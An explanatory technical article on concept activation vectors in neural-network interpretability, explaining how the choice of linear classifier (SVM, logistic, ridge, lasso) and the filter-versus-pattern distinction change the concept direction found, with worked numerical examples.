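# Concept activation vectors: how the choice of linear classifier changes the direction found

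## What a concept activation vector is and how one is fitted

A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction inside a neural network that represents a concept people can name, such as stripes, the colour red, or a ruler beside a mole in a medical photograph. Researchers use CAVs to find out whether a network has learned a concept and whether its predictions depend on it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs together with a test called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), and most later work starts from its method. The method takes the vector from a linear classifier. Several kinds of linear classifier can be used, and they produce different vectors from the same data.

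A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer computes one number from the previous layer's output. For a given input, a layer with m neurons therefore produces a list of m numbers, its activations, which we can treat as a point in m-dimensional space. m is often very large. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,352 dimensions for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and just over a million for the last layer of EVA-02-L/14, a more recent classifier.

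Some neurons respond to a single concept, such as stripes or wheels, but many respond to several unrelated things, and a network can also spread one feature over many neurons. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for concepts in combinations of neurons, building on earlier findings that a simple linear classifier can detect meaningful properties in the activations of a network's middle layers. If the activations of striped images lie mostly to one side of the activations of other images, then the direction pointing to that side is a candidate for "more striped". This assumes that the same direction represents the concept everywhere in the layer's activation space. Some researchers drop that assumption and represent a concept as a region instead.

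### From a set of examples to a vector

The analyst chooses a concept and defines it by collecting examples. The concept does not have to be one of the network's classes, and the examples can come from outside its training data. Small sets can be enough. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine to test which concepts mattered for the class "dumbbell", and Schmalwasser and colleagues used 60 images with the concept and 60 random ones. The examples with the concept and those without it together form the probe set. Each example has a concept label t, which is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent.

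The counterexamples matter as much as the examples. The appliedAI TransferLab commentary *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* warns that carelessly chosen counterexamples could turn a vector for "male" into one for "human with suit". In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) fitted classifiers for clinical concepts in a network that classifies skin lesions. With random images as counterexamples, these classifiers reached only 50–65% accuracy, little better than guessing. With images labelled "absent" for the concept, accuracy rose to 60–75%. Classifiers for rulers and dark image corners, which have nothing to do with medicine, reached 80–90%.

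The next step is to choose a layer. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers could pick out colours throughout a network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the later layers. Classifiers can be accurate in two layers and still lead to different conclusions about a concept. On Elements, a synthetic dataset of simple coloured shapes, Nicolson and colleagues found that "cross" appeared to count in favour of a class in one layer and against it in the next. They advise fitting CAVs in more than one layer.

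The analyst then runs the probe set through the network, without changing the network, and records the activations. In a convolutional network the neurons form channels, each of which applies the same detector at every position in the image. The original method flattens the activations from every channel and position into one list. For ResNet50's last convolutional layer, which has 2,048 channels at each position in a 7-by-7 grid, this gives the 100,352 numbers mentioned above. Pooling instead keeps only the average or the maximum of each channel over all positions, which leaves 2,048 numbers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats the choice between flattening and pooling as a setting to be decided by experiment. The choice affects what the vector means, because a flattened list preserves position. Nicolson and colleagues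 showed that a probe set whose stripes are all on the left then yields a vector for "stripes on the left".

Now the fitting proper. A linear classifier computes

$$y = w \cdot a + b$$

where a is the list of activations, w a list of weights (one per activation), and b a constant. The dot means: multiply each weight by its activation and add up the results. Training adjusts w and b so that y is positive for examples with the concept and negative for the rest. The points where y is exactly zero form the decision boundary, a flat surface through activation space. For any two points on it, $w \cdot (a_1 - a_2) = 0$, so w is perpendicular to the surface. It is the surface's normal, and this normal is the CAV. A surface has two normals, pointing opposite ways, and the analyst takes the one on the side of the concept. Dividing by the length of w gives a vector of length 1.

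The usual classifier is a linear support vector machine. Logistic, ridge and lasso regression are the common substitutes, and each uses a different criterion for a good fit.

Every fitted classifier should be tested on examples that were not used to train it. Nicolson and colleagues put typical accuracy at 80–95%. If accuracy is near 50%, the vector is useless, and nothing else in the procedure reveals the problem, because any two sets of images will produce a vector.

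### The TCAV score

A good classifier shows that the concept is encoded in the layer. Whether the network uses it is a separate matter, and TCAV addresses that one. Write $h_k(a)$ for the network's output for class k, seen as a function of the activations a at the chosen layer. Its gradient, $\nabla h_k(a)$, lists how fast the output rises as each activation increases. Multiplying the gradient by the CAV, v, gives the sensitivity for one input x:

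$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

This is the rate at which the class output changes when the activations move a very small step along v. The TCAV score is the share of inputs of class k for which the rate is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of class-}k\text{ inputs with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of class-}k\text{ inputs}}$$

In a made-up example, a layer has two neurons and a classifier for "striped" has weights (3, 4). Dividing the weights by their length, 5, gives the CAV v = (0.6, 0.8). The table below lists the gradients for four zebra images. For image A, the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 0.4. The last column gives the sensitivities for another vector, u = (0, 1), which a different classifier might have returned.

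| Zebra image | Gradient of the "zebra" output | Sensitivity along v | Sensitivity along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 0.4 | −1 |
| B | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| D | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.1 | −0.25 |

Along v, three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Along u, the score is 0.5. Yet u and v point in fairly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Cosine similarity, the usual measure, is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors, and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

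A score near 1 means that the concept mostly raises the class output, a score near 0 means that it mostly lowers it, and a score around 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. Only the sign of each sensitivity counts, so a sensitivity of 0.1 counts as much as one of 1.4. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) object to this in *α-TCAV* because when the true sensitivity is close to zero, a tiny change in the CAV flips the sign, and a larger probe set does not fix the problem. They replace the sign with a graded value.

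Kim and colleagues guarded against meaningless vectors by refitting the CAV many times, typically 500, with new random counterexamples each time. They kept a result only if a t-test showed that the scores differed from 0.5. In two well-known image classifiers, the concepts that passed included red for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and "female" for aprons, an association nobody had intended the network to learn.

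They also tested the method in a case where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Testing the networks on pictures without captions indicated whether each had relied on the image or the text. TCAV scores closely matched these results for the two classes reported, cabs and cucumbers. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, were much worse at conveying which concept mattered more. The 50 people who looked at them picked the more important concept 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The result is encouraging for TCAV, but it compares a computed score with people's reading of pictures, and it does not test whether the CAV itself pointed in the right direction.

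### Detecting, testing, changing

People use the finished vector in three ways, the simplest of which is detection. The dot product of an input's activations with the CAV, called its projection, scores how strongly the concept is present. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well this score separates the two groups. The AUC is the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. If two striped images score 3 and 1 and two plain ones score 2 and 0, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Detection can also help people browse images. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their cosine similarity to a CAV for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes.

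The second use is testing whether a prediction depends on the concept, with TCAV or a relative of it.

The third is to change what the network does. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, describes a method that takes an image the network has misclassified and adds a weighted sum of CAVs to its activations, choosing the weights so that the network classifies the image correctly. A more lasting intervention is ClArC (Class Artifact Compensation), a family of methods for making a network unlearn a shortcut, such as treating a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer. One version retrains the network with an extra penalty equal to the square of the sensitivity S(x), so that the output stops responding to movement along the ruler's CAV. If that CAV points partly towards another feature, the method also penalises sensitivity to that feature.

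### Two questions, two vectors

The CAV described so far is the weight vector of a classifier, meaning the weights on the activations that best predict the concept label. Pahde and colleagues call this vector a filter. A pattern instead describes how the activations differ, on average, when the concept is present. A filter is found by predicting the label from all the activations together, whereas a pattern is found by predicting each neuron's activation separately from the label. When the labels are all +1 or −1, the pattern can be computed without a classifier, as the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it (the difference of means).

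Suppose two neurons average 5 and 2 on striped images and 1 and 2 on the others. The pattern-CAV is (4, 0), because the second neuron's average is the same for both groups. A filter-CAV may still give the second neuron a sizeable weight if that helps to cancel noise in the first. FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, computes a pattern-CAV. It subtracts the mean of all examples from the mean of those with the concept, which gives a shorter vector in the same direction as the difference between the two groups' means.

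In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) tested whether a speaker's gender, age or first language affected the marks given by two automatic graders of spoken English. One grader uses transcripts and is built on the language model BERT. The other also uses the audio and is built on the speech model Whisper. Their CAVs are filters, the weight vectors of a support-vector-type classifier fitted with a hinge loss, a penalty on large squared weights (an L2 penalty), and extra weight for the rarer group. In one layer of the Whisper grader, the classifier identified gender with 85% accuracy, but the CAV was almost perpendicular to the gradient of the score, so the grader encoded gender but hardly used it in marking. The 85% may overstate how well the classifier separates gender, because Labroo and colleagues measured accuracy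 on the same speakers they used for fitting, and the layer has 2,048 dimensions for at most 1,657 speakers, which makes separation easy.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) explains image classifiers with heat maps for concepts such as "yellow beak". It finds candidate concepts automatically and uses a segmentation model to cut the matching regions out of the images. Its concept activation vector (CAV) is the difference between the mean activations of regions with the concept and regions showing other concepts. Elisha and colleagues chose this over a support vector machine because they consider the means less sensitive to outliers and to the choice of sample, citing earlier work by Martin and Weller. Averaging the CAV over image positions leaves one weight per channel, and applying those weights to a new image's activations shows where the concept appears.

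Pahde and colleagues recommend patterns for work that needs an accurate direction, especially sensitivity tests, but say filters may be better for deciding whether a concept is present. Labroo and colleagues used a filter for their sensitivity test, while ConEx uses a pattern to locate concepts.

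## Why the best separating direction can differ from the concept's direction

The theory of filters and patterns comes from neuroscience. Each measurement in a brain recording is a list of numbers, one per channel, like the activations of a network layer. A channel may be an electrode on the scalp, as in electroencephalography (EEG), or a small block of tissue in a functional MRI scan. Researchers often train a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart from these measurements, then take a large weight on a channel as evidence that the brain region behind it is involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that a channel can have a large weight even if it contains no signal related to the mental states, and that a channel that does contain such a signal can have a small weight. A surgeon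 who used these weights to decide where to cut could therefore remove the wrong tissue.

The simplest example from Haufe and colleagues has two channels. Channel 1 picks up the signal of interest, s, plus the patient's heartbeat, d. Channel 2 picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 leaves exactly s, so the best weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equal in magnitude, even though channel 2 contains none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues call the heartbeat a distractor, a term that covers any variation unrelated to what is being studied, whether random noise or another brain process.

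Neither the sign nor the size of a weight reliably shows whether a feature is related to the target. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, gives an example with two features, one equal to the target minus some noise and the other equal to that noise. Adding them predicts the target perfectly, so both get a weight of 1 and look equally relevant, even though the second is pure noise.

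A channel with the same average in both groups can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the group averages are 3 apart in channel 1 and identical in channel 2. The noise has a variance of 1.02 in channel 1 and 0.15 in channel 2, with a covariance of −0.30. The noise in channel 1 therefore tends to be −2 times the noise in channel 2 (−0.30 / 0.15 = −2), so adding twice channel 2 to channel 1 cancels much of it. The best weights are in this 1 to 2 ratio, with the larger weight on channel 2. The resulting score has a correlation of 0.92 with the group label, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone.

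### Forward and backward models

Haufe and colleagues explain these cases by distinguishing two kinds of model. A backward model goes from the data to the label. In the notation of concept activation vectors, with activations a, weights w and label t, it is

$$w \cdot a \approx t$$

where a and t are measured from their averages, so that the constant b drops out. A forward model goes from the label to the data:

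$$a = p\,t + d$$

The filter w has to detect the concept, whose pattern is p, and suppress the distractor d. If it only had to detect the concept, the best weights would be the pattern itself. Suppressing the distractor moves w away from p, towards a direction in which the distractor varies little. Each weight combines both effects, and the weight vector alone is not enough to separate them.

The pattern that belongs to a filter can nevertheless be recovered with the help of the data. Write s = w · a for the filter's score, and look for a pattern p such that

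$$a = p\,s + e$$

where the remainder e is uncorrelated with the score. This condition makes sure that p accounts for everything in the activations that varies with the score. Now take the covariance of both sides with s. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is zero when they are uncorrelated. The term with e drops out, which leaves cov(a, s) = p var(s). Because s is a weighted sum of the activations, cov(a, s) equals Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, a table with the covariance of neurons i and j in row i and column j, and the variances on the diagonal. Hence

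$$p = \frac{\Sigma w}{\operatorname{var}(s)}$$

Haufe and colleagues prove the general version for several scores and show that the solution is unique. Each neuron's entry in the pattern is its covariance with the score, up to a common factor. In the heartbeat example, the score is s, and channel 2's entry is zero because channel 2 is uncorrelated with s. The conversion also works in reverse. Combining a pattern from one dataset with the covariance matrix of a second gives the filter that best extracts the same signal from the second dataset.

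With some classifiers the detour through the filter is unnecessary. Ordinary least-squares regression returns w = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, t), where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ undoes the inverse and leaves cov(a, t), the covariance of each neuron with the label. The same holds for linear discriminant analysis, which is the optimal classifier when both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance. Its filter is proportional to

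$$\Sigma^{-1}(m_+ - m_-)$$

where m₊ and m₋ are the mean activations with and without the concept. Its pattern is proportional to m₊ − m₋, the difference of means. The match is no longer exact for classifiers with a penalty on large weights or with a loss other than the squared error.

Haufe and colleagues simulated recordings from 64 channels in an 8-by-8 grid, with the signal in the upper left and lower left corners and a distractor in the upper left and upper right corners. The signal made up 10% of the data, the distractor 60% and other noise 30%. Over 100 simulated datasets, the weights of an unpenalised classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern, and penalised versions reached 0.65 and 0.76. Converting the same weights into patterns raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99. Every classifier had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal.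 These weights were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test, so refitting a classifier many times does not protect against this error.

The covariance of each channel with the label, which needs no classifier, did as well as the converted patterns. The correlation did worse, at 0.87, because it divides the covariance by the spread of each variable. A strong distractor increases a channel's spread, so the correlation was almost zero in the corner that signal and distractor shared. The simulation favours patterns in one respect, because Haufe and colleagues generated the data from a forward model. This is realistic for EEG, because electrical signals from different parts of the brain add up at the scalp. Neuroscientists still use the conversion. For instance, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings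 of brain activity because raw weights can be large for sources that only help to cancel correlated noise.

### From brain recordings to network weights

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, applied the argument to artificial neural networks. They studied methods that explain a prediction by tracing it back to the input, starting with a two-dimensional case where the right answer is known. The data vary along (1, 0) with the label and along (1, 1) with a distractor. The filter that recovers the label exactly is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the distractor and 45 degrees from the signal direction, (1, 0).

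When the distractor's direction changes, the weight vector's direction must change too, whereas a change in the signal's direction affects only the weight vector's length or sign. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the distractor largely determines the direction of a weight vector. Their example overstates this somewhat because it has two dimensions, where only one line is perpendicular to the distractor. In a layer with thousands of neurons and a handful of distractors, many directions are perpendicular to all the distractors, and the signal helps determine which one the classifier uses. In both cases, the weight vector alone is not enough to identify the signal's direction.

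Kindermans and colleagues then checked whether the problem arises in a real network, the image classifier VGG-16. Each neuron in it computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so its weight vector is a filter. The matching pattern is the covariance of the inputs with the neuron's output, divided by the variance of the output. They used each direction to estimate the signal in the neuron's input, subtracted the estimate, and measured how well the remainder could predict the neuron's output. If the direction is good, the remainder predicts the output poorly. The weight vectors did reasonably well in the first layer, but hardly better than random directions in higher layers. The patterns removed far more of the information in every layer. However, the patterns had an advantage, because Kindermans and colleagues derived them by minimising the same covariance that the test measures, so the poor result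 for the weights is more informative than the good result for the patterns.

In another of their tests, heat maps made from the simple pattern performed poorly, no better than those made from the weights. They masked image patches in the order of importance given by each heat map and recorded how quickly the network's confidence in its original prediction fell. The best heat maps, by a wide margin, came from a version with one pattern for inputs that activate a neuron and another for inputs that do not. This is because of the rectifier, the step that sets a neuron's negative outputs to zero. A neuron only needs to cancel distractors for inputs that activate it, so a single linear description of signal and distractor may not fit all inputs. Concept vectors raise a simpler problem than heat maps for whole networks, but the forward model is still an assumption in a network layer in a way that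 it is not for scalp recordings.

### One regression per neuron

Pahde, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *PatClArC*, took the formula from Kindermans and colleagues and put the concept label in place of the neuron's output. The result was the first pattern-CAV. Pahde and colleagues later developed it in *Navigating Neural Space*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, where they derive it as a set of ordinary regressions on the label, one per neuron:

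$$a_j \approx p_j\,t + b_j$$

For neuron j, we choose the slope $p_j$ and the constant $b_j$ that minimise the sum of squared errors over the probe set. The best constant makes the line pass through the two averages, $\bar a_j$ and $\bar t$. What remains is to minimise

$$\sum_i \left[(a_{ij} - \bar a_j) - p_j(t_i - \bar t)\right]^2$$

where i runs over the examples. Setting the derivative with respect to $p_j$ to zero gives

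$$p_j = \frac{\sum_i (a_{ij} - \bar a_j)(t_i - \bar t)}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a_j, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}$$

The pattern-CAV is the vector of all the neurons' slopes. The formula for neuron j's slope involves no other neuron, so a neuron cannot get a non-zero slope by helping to cancel a distractor in another neuron.

The difference of means follows from this slope when the label is yes-or-no. It is easiest to code the label as 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Let q be the share of examples with the concept. Then the average label is q and its variance is q(1 − q). In the covariance, the examples with the concept contribute $q(1-q)(m_+ - \bar a)$ and the others contribute $-q(1-q)(m_- - \bar a)$. The overall mean $\bar a$ cancels, so

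$$\operatorname{cov}(a,t) = q(1-q)(m_+ - m_-)$$

and dividing by the variance leaves m₊ − m₋. The share q has dropped out, so unequal group sizes do not bias the result.

With labels of +1 and −1, the slope is half the difference between the mean activations, because going from "absent" to "present" is a step of 2. Suppose a neuron has activations of 4 and 6 on two striped images, and 0, 1 and 2 on three plain ones. The means are 5 and 1, a difference of 4. The covariance is 1.92 and the variance of the label is 0.96, so the slope is 2. Every neuron's slope is halved, so the direction does not change.

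The formula also shows why noise does not tilt the pattern. Suppose we add noise η to a neuron that has an average of zero and is independent of the label t. This adds the average of η(t − t̄) to the covariance. Because η and t are independent, that is the average of η times the average of t − t̄, and both are zero. Equivalently, the noise averages to zero within each group, so the group means stay the same. This holds even if many neurons share the same noise, because each neuron's regression is fitted separately.

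This holds in expectation, but in a small probe set the averages do not cancel perfectly, and the pattern-CAV will miss the true direction by an amount that shrinks as the set grows. Other features must also be independent of the label. If bright images are more often striped, the difference of means contains brightness as well as stripes.

### Two neurons, worked through

A made-up layer with two neurons shows how far apart the two directions can be. Stripes raise neuron 1's activation by 1 and don't affect neuron 2. Brightness shifts both neurons by the same amount z, which has a variance of 0.5 and doesn't depend on whether the image has stripes. Each neuron also has independent noise with a variance of 0.25. Half of the images are striped, and z and the noise are normally distributed.

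Within each group, each neuron then has a variance of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The covariance between them is 0.5, since brightness is all they share. The within-group covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma_w = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

The difference of means, and so the pattern, is (1, 0).

We can find the filter by comparing scores of the form a₁ − k a₂. Stripes raise the score by 1 whatever k is, so the best k is the one that minimizes the score's variance within each group. Brightness contributes 0.5(1 − k)² to this variance, and the neurons' own noise contributes 0.25(1 + k²). Raising k from 0 to 1 reduces the effect of brightness but adds more of neuron 2's noise.

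| Weights | Variance from brightness | Variance from the neurons' own noise | Total | Angle to the concept | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0° | 0.79 |
| (1, −1/3) | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 18.4° | 0.84 |
| (1, −2/3) | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 33.7° | 0.86 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 45° | 0.84 |

The total is smallest at k = 2/3, so the optimal filter is proportional to (1, −2/3), or (0.75, −0.5). The formula for linear discriminant analysis, Σ_w⁻¹(1, 0), gives the same direction. The AUC in the last column is the chance that a random striped image scores higher than a random plain one. It follows from the variance, because the difference between the two scores has a mean of 1 and twice the within-group variance.

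The filter separates striped from plain images better than the pattern does because it subtracts the brightness that neuron 2 registers. Without the neurons' own noise, for example, a dark striped image with z = −1 has activations (0, −1), and a fairly bright plain image with z = 0.5 has activations (0.5, 0.5). The pattern uses only neuron 1, so the striped image scores 0 and the plain image 0.5, which is the wrong order. With the filter, the striped image scores 0.67 and the plain image 0.17.

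The filter is therefore better for detecting stripes, but it points 33.7 degrees away from the direction in which stripes change the layer's activations. Moving the activations along the filter raises neuron 1 and lowers neuron 2, but adding stripes to a picture does not lower neuron 2. A larger probe set would not reduce the angle, because the calculation already uses the exact covariances.

Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix recovers the pattern. The conversion calls for the total covariance, which includes the spread that the stripes themselves cause. With half the images striped, they add 0.25 to the variance of neuron 1:

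$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the direction (1, 0). In the second row, the terms from neuron 2's covariance with neuron 1 and from its own variance cancel exactly, so neuron 2 is uncorrelated with the score despite its sizeable weight.

The cancellation is exact only because the filter is optimal. Applying the same multiplication to (1, −1), a slightly worse classifier, gives (0.5, −0.25), which is still 26.6 degrees from the concept's direction. Haufe and colleagues note more generally that a converted pattern is only as good as the filter's extraction of the signal, and they suggest checking the classifier's accuracy before interpreting the pattern. The difference of means does not depend on a classifier and stays at (1, 0).

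### Turning and rescaling the distractor

The example is one case of a more general result by Pahde and colleagues. They keep the concept at (1, 0), give each neuron its own noise of variance σ², and add a distractor of variance 1 along the direction (sin τ, cos τ). At τ = 0° the distractor is perpendicular to the concept, and at τ = 90° it is parallel to it. For weights (w₁, w₂), the variance of the score within a group is

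$$\sigma^2(w_1^2 + w_2^2) + (w_1\sin\tau + w_2\cos\tau)^2$$

Only w₁ affects how far apart the group means are. Holding it fixed and minimising over w₂ gives

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}$$

With σ² = 0.25 and τ = 45°, this is −0.5/0.75 = −2/3, as in the two-neuron example. The next table gives the angle between filter and concept for other values.

| Distractor angle τ | Filter's error, σ² = 0.25 | Filter's error, σ² = 0.01 |
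|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 30° | 23.4° | 29.7° |
| 45° | 33.7° | 44.4° |
| 60° | 40.9° | 59.0° |
| 75° | 38.3° | 72.9° |
| 90° | 0° | 0° |

When the neurons have little noise of their own, cancelling the distractor adds almost no noise. The filter is then nearly perpendicular to the distractor, as in the example by Kindermans and colleagues, and the closer the distractor comes to the concept, the further the filter turns from the concept's direction. At exactly 90°, the distractor affects only neuron 1, so neuron 2 can't help cancel it and the filter returns to the concept's direction. The pattern stays at (1, 0) throughout. The toy experiment in *PatClArC* showed the same contrast for a support vector machine, whose vector rotated with the distractor while the pattern stayed the same.

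Pahde and colleagues also prove that the tilted vector does better on the quantities that real classifiers optimise. For logistic regression, they show that if two weight vectors separate the means equally well, the one with the smaller variance has the higher expected likelihood, which is what logistic regression maximises. For support vector machines, they show that the tilted vector has the wider expected margin (the gap between the two groups) once the sample is large enough. This second proof is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a flat surface separates the groups perfectly, which becomes less and less likely as the sample grows if the noise is normally distributed.

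The units in which activations are measured can also make the two vectors point in different directions. In the two-neuron example, suppose we multiply all activations of neuron 1 by 10. The concept now shifts that neuron by 10, and the pattern becomes (10, 0). A tenth of the former weight on neuron 1 now produces the same scores, so the filter becomes (0.075, −0.5), which is 81.5 degrees away from the concept instead of 33.7. Pahde and colleagues prove that with unpenalised logistic regression, multiplying a neuron's activations by any factor always divides its weight by that factor. The neuron's entry in the pattern is instead multiplied by the factor. The pattern therefore changes with the scaling, although they describe it as invariant. If a concept shifts both neurons, rescaling one of them changes the direction of both the concept and the pattern.

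### When filter and pattern coincide

The optimal filter, Σ_w⁻¹(m₊ − m₋), has the same direction as the difference of means when that difference is an eigenvector of the within-group covariance matrix Σ_w, meaning that multiplying it by Σ_w changes only its length. Noise along the concept's direction is then uncorrelated with noise in every perpendicular direction. Tilting the classifier's vector would not improve the separation, because the perpendicular directions contain no information that could help cancel the noise along the concept's direction.

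The best separating direction always matches the concept's direction when noise is equally strong in all directions and uncorrelated between neurons. Kindermans and colleagues note that no choice of direction can cancel such noise, so the shortest weight vector that recovers the label lies along the signal. Haufe and colleagues give uncorrelated channels as the condition for a match, and add that real brain data hardly ever satisfy it. However, lack of correlation does not guarantee a match if some neurons are noisier than others. If two uncorrelated neurons have noise variances of 1 and 4, and the concept shifts both by 1, the optimal filter is (1, 0.25), which gives more weight to the less noisy neuron and is 31 degrees from the concept's direction.

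Filter and pattern can agree even when the noise is strongly correlated. In the two-neuron layer, suppose the concept raised both neurons by 1, the same direction as brightness. Then Σ_w(1, 1) = (1.25, 1.25), so filter and pattern both point along (1, 1). This agreement does not guarantee that the groups are easy to tell apart. Here the AUC is only 0.81, because a change in brightness looks just like the concept. If the concept instead raises neuron 1 by 1 and lowers neuron 2 by 1, filter and pattern again agree, but brightness cancels out and the AUC is 0.98.

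The optimal filter can't be computed this directly in a real layer, because the formula requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, and an estimated covariance matrix has no inverse when there are fewer examples than neurons. With 120 images and 100,352 activations, as in the ResNet50 layer mentioned earlier, infinitely many weight vectors fit the labels perfectly. The classifier's loss function and its penalty on large weights determine which one training produces.

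## What support vector machines, logistic, ridge and lasso regression each return

The four classifiers share one form. If we multiply an example's score by its concept label, we get its signed score,

$$u = t\,(w \cdot a + b)$$

which is positive when the example lies on the right side of the decision boundary. Each classifier looks for the w and b that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(u_i) + \lambda\,P(w)$$

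where n is the number of examples, L is the loss on one example, P is a penalty on large weights and λ is the strength of that penalty. The constant b normally carries no penalty.

| Classifier | Loss L(u) | Penalty P(w) |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (SVM) | max(0, 1 − u), the hinge loss | Σ wⱼ² |
| Logistic regression | log(1 + e⁻ᵘ) | none, or Σ wⱼ² |
| Ridge regression | (1 − u)² | Σ wⱼ² |
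| Lasso regression | ½(1 − u)² | Σ \|wⱼ\| |

The hinge loss is zero for any example with a signed score u of at least 1. Logistic regression gives an example's correct label the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and its loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, so minimising it maximises the log-likelihood. Ridge and lasso treat the labels +1 and −1 as numbers to predict. Their loss is the squared error (t − y)², which equals (1 − u)² because t² = 1. The factor of ½ for lasso only changes the scale of λ.

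### Which examples count

With an L2 penalty, the solution is always a weighted sum of the examples. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to w to zero gives

$$w = \frac{1}{2\lambda n}\sum_i g_i\,t_i\,a_i$$

where $g_i$ is the slope at which example i's loss would fall if its signed score rose. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives $\sum_i g_i t_i = 0$, so the examples with the concept have the same total weight as those without it. The CAV therefore points from a weighted average of the examples without the concept to a weighted average of those with it. If all examples in a group had equal weight, this would be the difference of means. The classifiers differ in how they weight the examples:

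| Signed score u | −1 (wrong side) | 0 (on the boundary) | 1 | 3 (far on the right side) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 1 | 1 | between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Logistic | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Ridge | 4 | 2 | 0 | −4 |

An SVM gives no weight to examples that are well on the correct side of the boundary. Only the support vectors, which lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, affect the direction. Logistic regression gives examples gradually less weight as they become easier to classify. Ridge regression gives a very easy example a negative weight, because a score of 3 overshoots the target of 1, so a picture full of vivid stripes can pull the ridge vector away from stripes.

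Whether means are less sensitive to outliers than an SVM, as Elisha and colleagues claim, depends on the kind of outlier. An extreme example far from the boundary on the correct side shifts the mean but leaves the SVM unchanged. A mislabelled example on the wrong side has little effect on the mean, where it is one of many, but is likely to be among the few support vectors that determine the SVM's direction.

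### A strong penalty leads back to the difference of means

As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and every score approaches the constant b. All examples in a group then have nearly the same signed score, so they contribute almost equally to the vector, which turns towards m₊ − m₋. For ridge and logistic regression, this happens regardless of the sizes of the two groups.

An SVM needs balanced groups to return the difference of means. With 20 striped images and 100 plain ones, the striped images have a total weight of at most 20, because no example can have a weight above 1, and the plain images must have the same total. Under a very strong penalty, roughly the 20 highest-scoring plain images get a weight of 1 and the other 80 get 0. The vector then points from the most stripe-like plain images to the striped ones. Reweighting the examples so that both groups count equally fixes this.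 DetoxAI, a software library that credits its CAV code to a repository by Pahde, does so for all its classifiers. With balanced groups, the SVM returns the difference of means exactly, not just in the limit, as soon as the penalty is strong enough to keep every signed score at or below 1.

For ridge regression we can follow the whole path from a weak penalty to a strong one. With activations and labels measured from their averages, the derivative of the objective is zero when

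$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\operatorname{cov}(a,t)$$

where Σ is the total covariance matrix and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At λ = 0 this is the least-squares filter. When λ is much larger than the variance of the activations along any direction, Σ hardly matters, and w is close to cov(a, t)/λ, which has the direction of the pattern.

The two-neuron layer from the previous section has a covariance of (0.5, 0) with the label, so the ridge filter is proportional to (0.75 + λ, −0.5). The last column of the table shows the pattern obtained by multiplying this filter by Σ.

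| λ | Ridge filter | Angle to the concept | AUC | Angle after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.67) | 33.7° | 0.86 | 0° |
| 1 | (1, −0.29) | 15.9° | 0.84 | 18.4° |
| 10 | (1, −0.05) | 2.7° | 0.80 | 25.5° |
| very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.79 | 26.6° |

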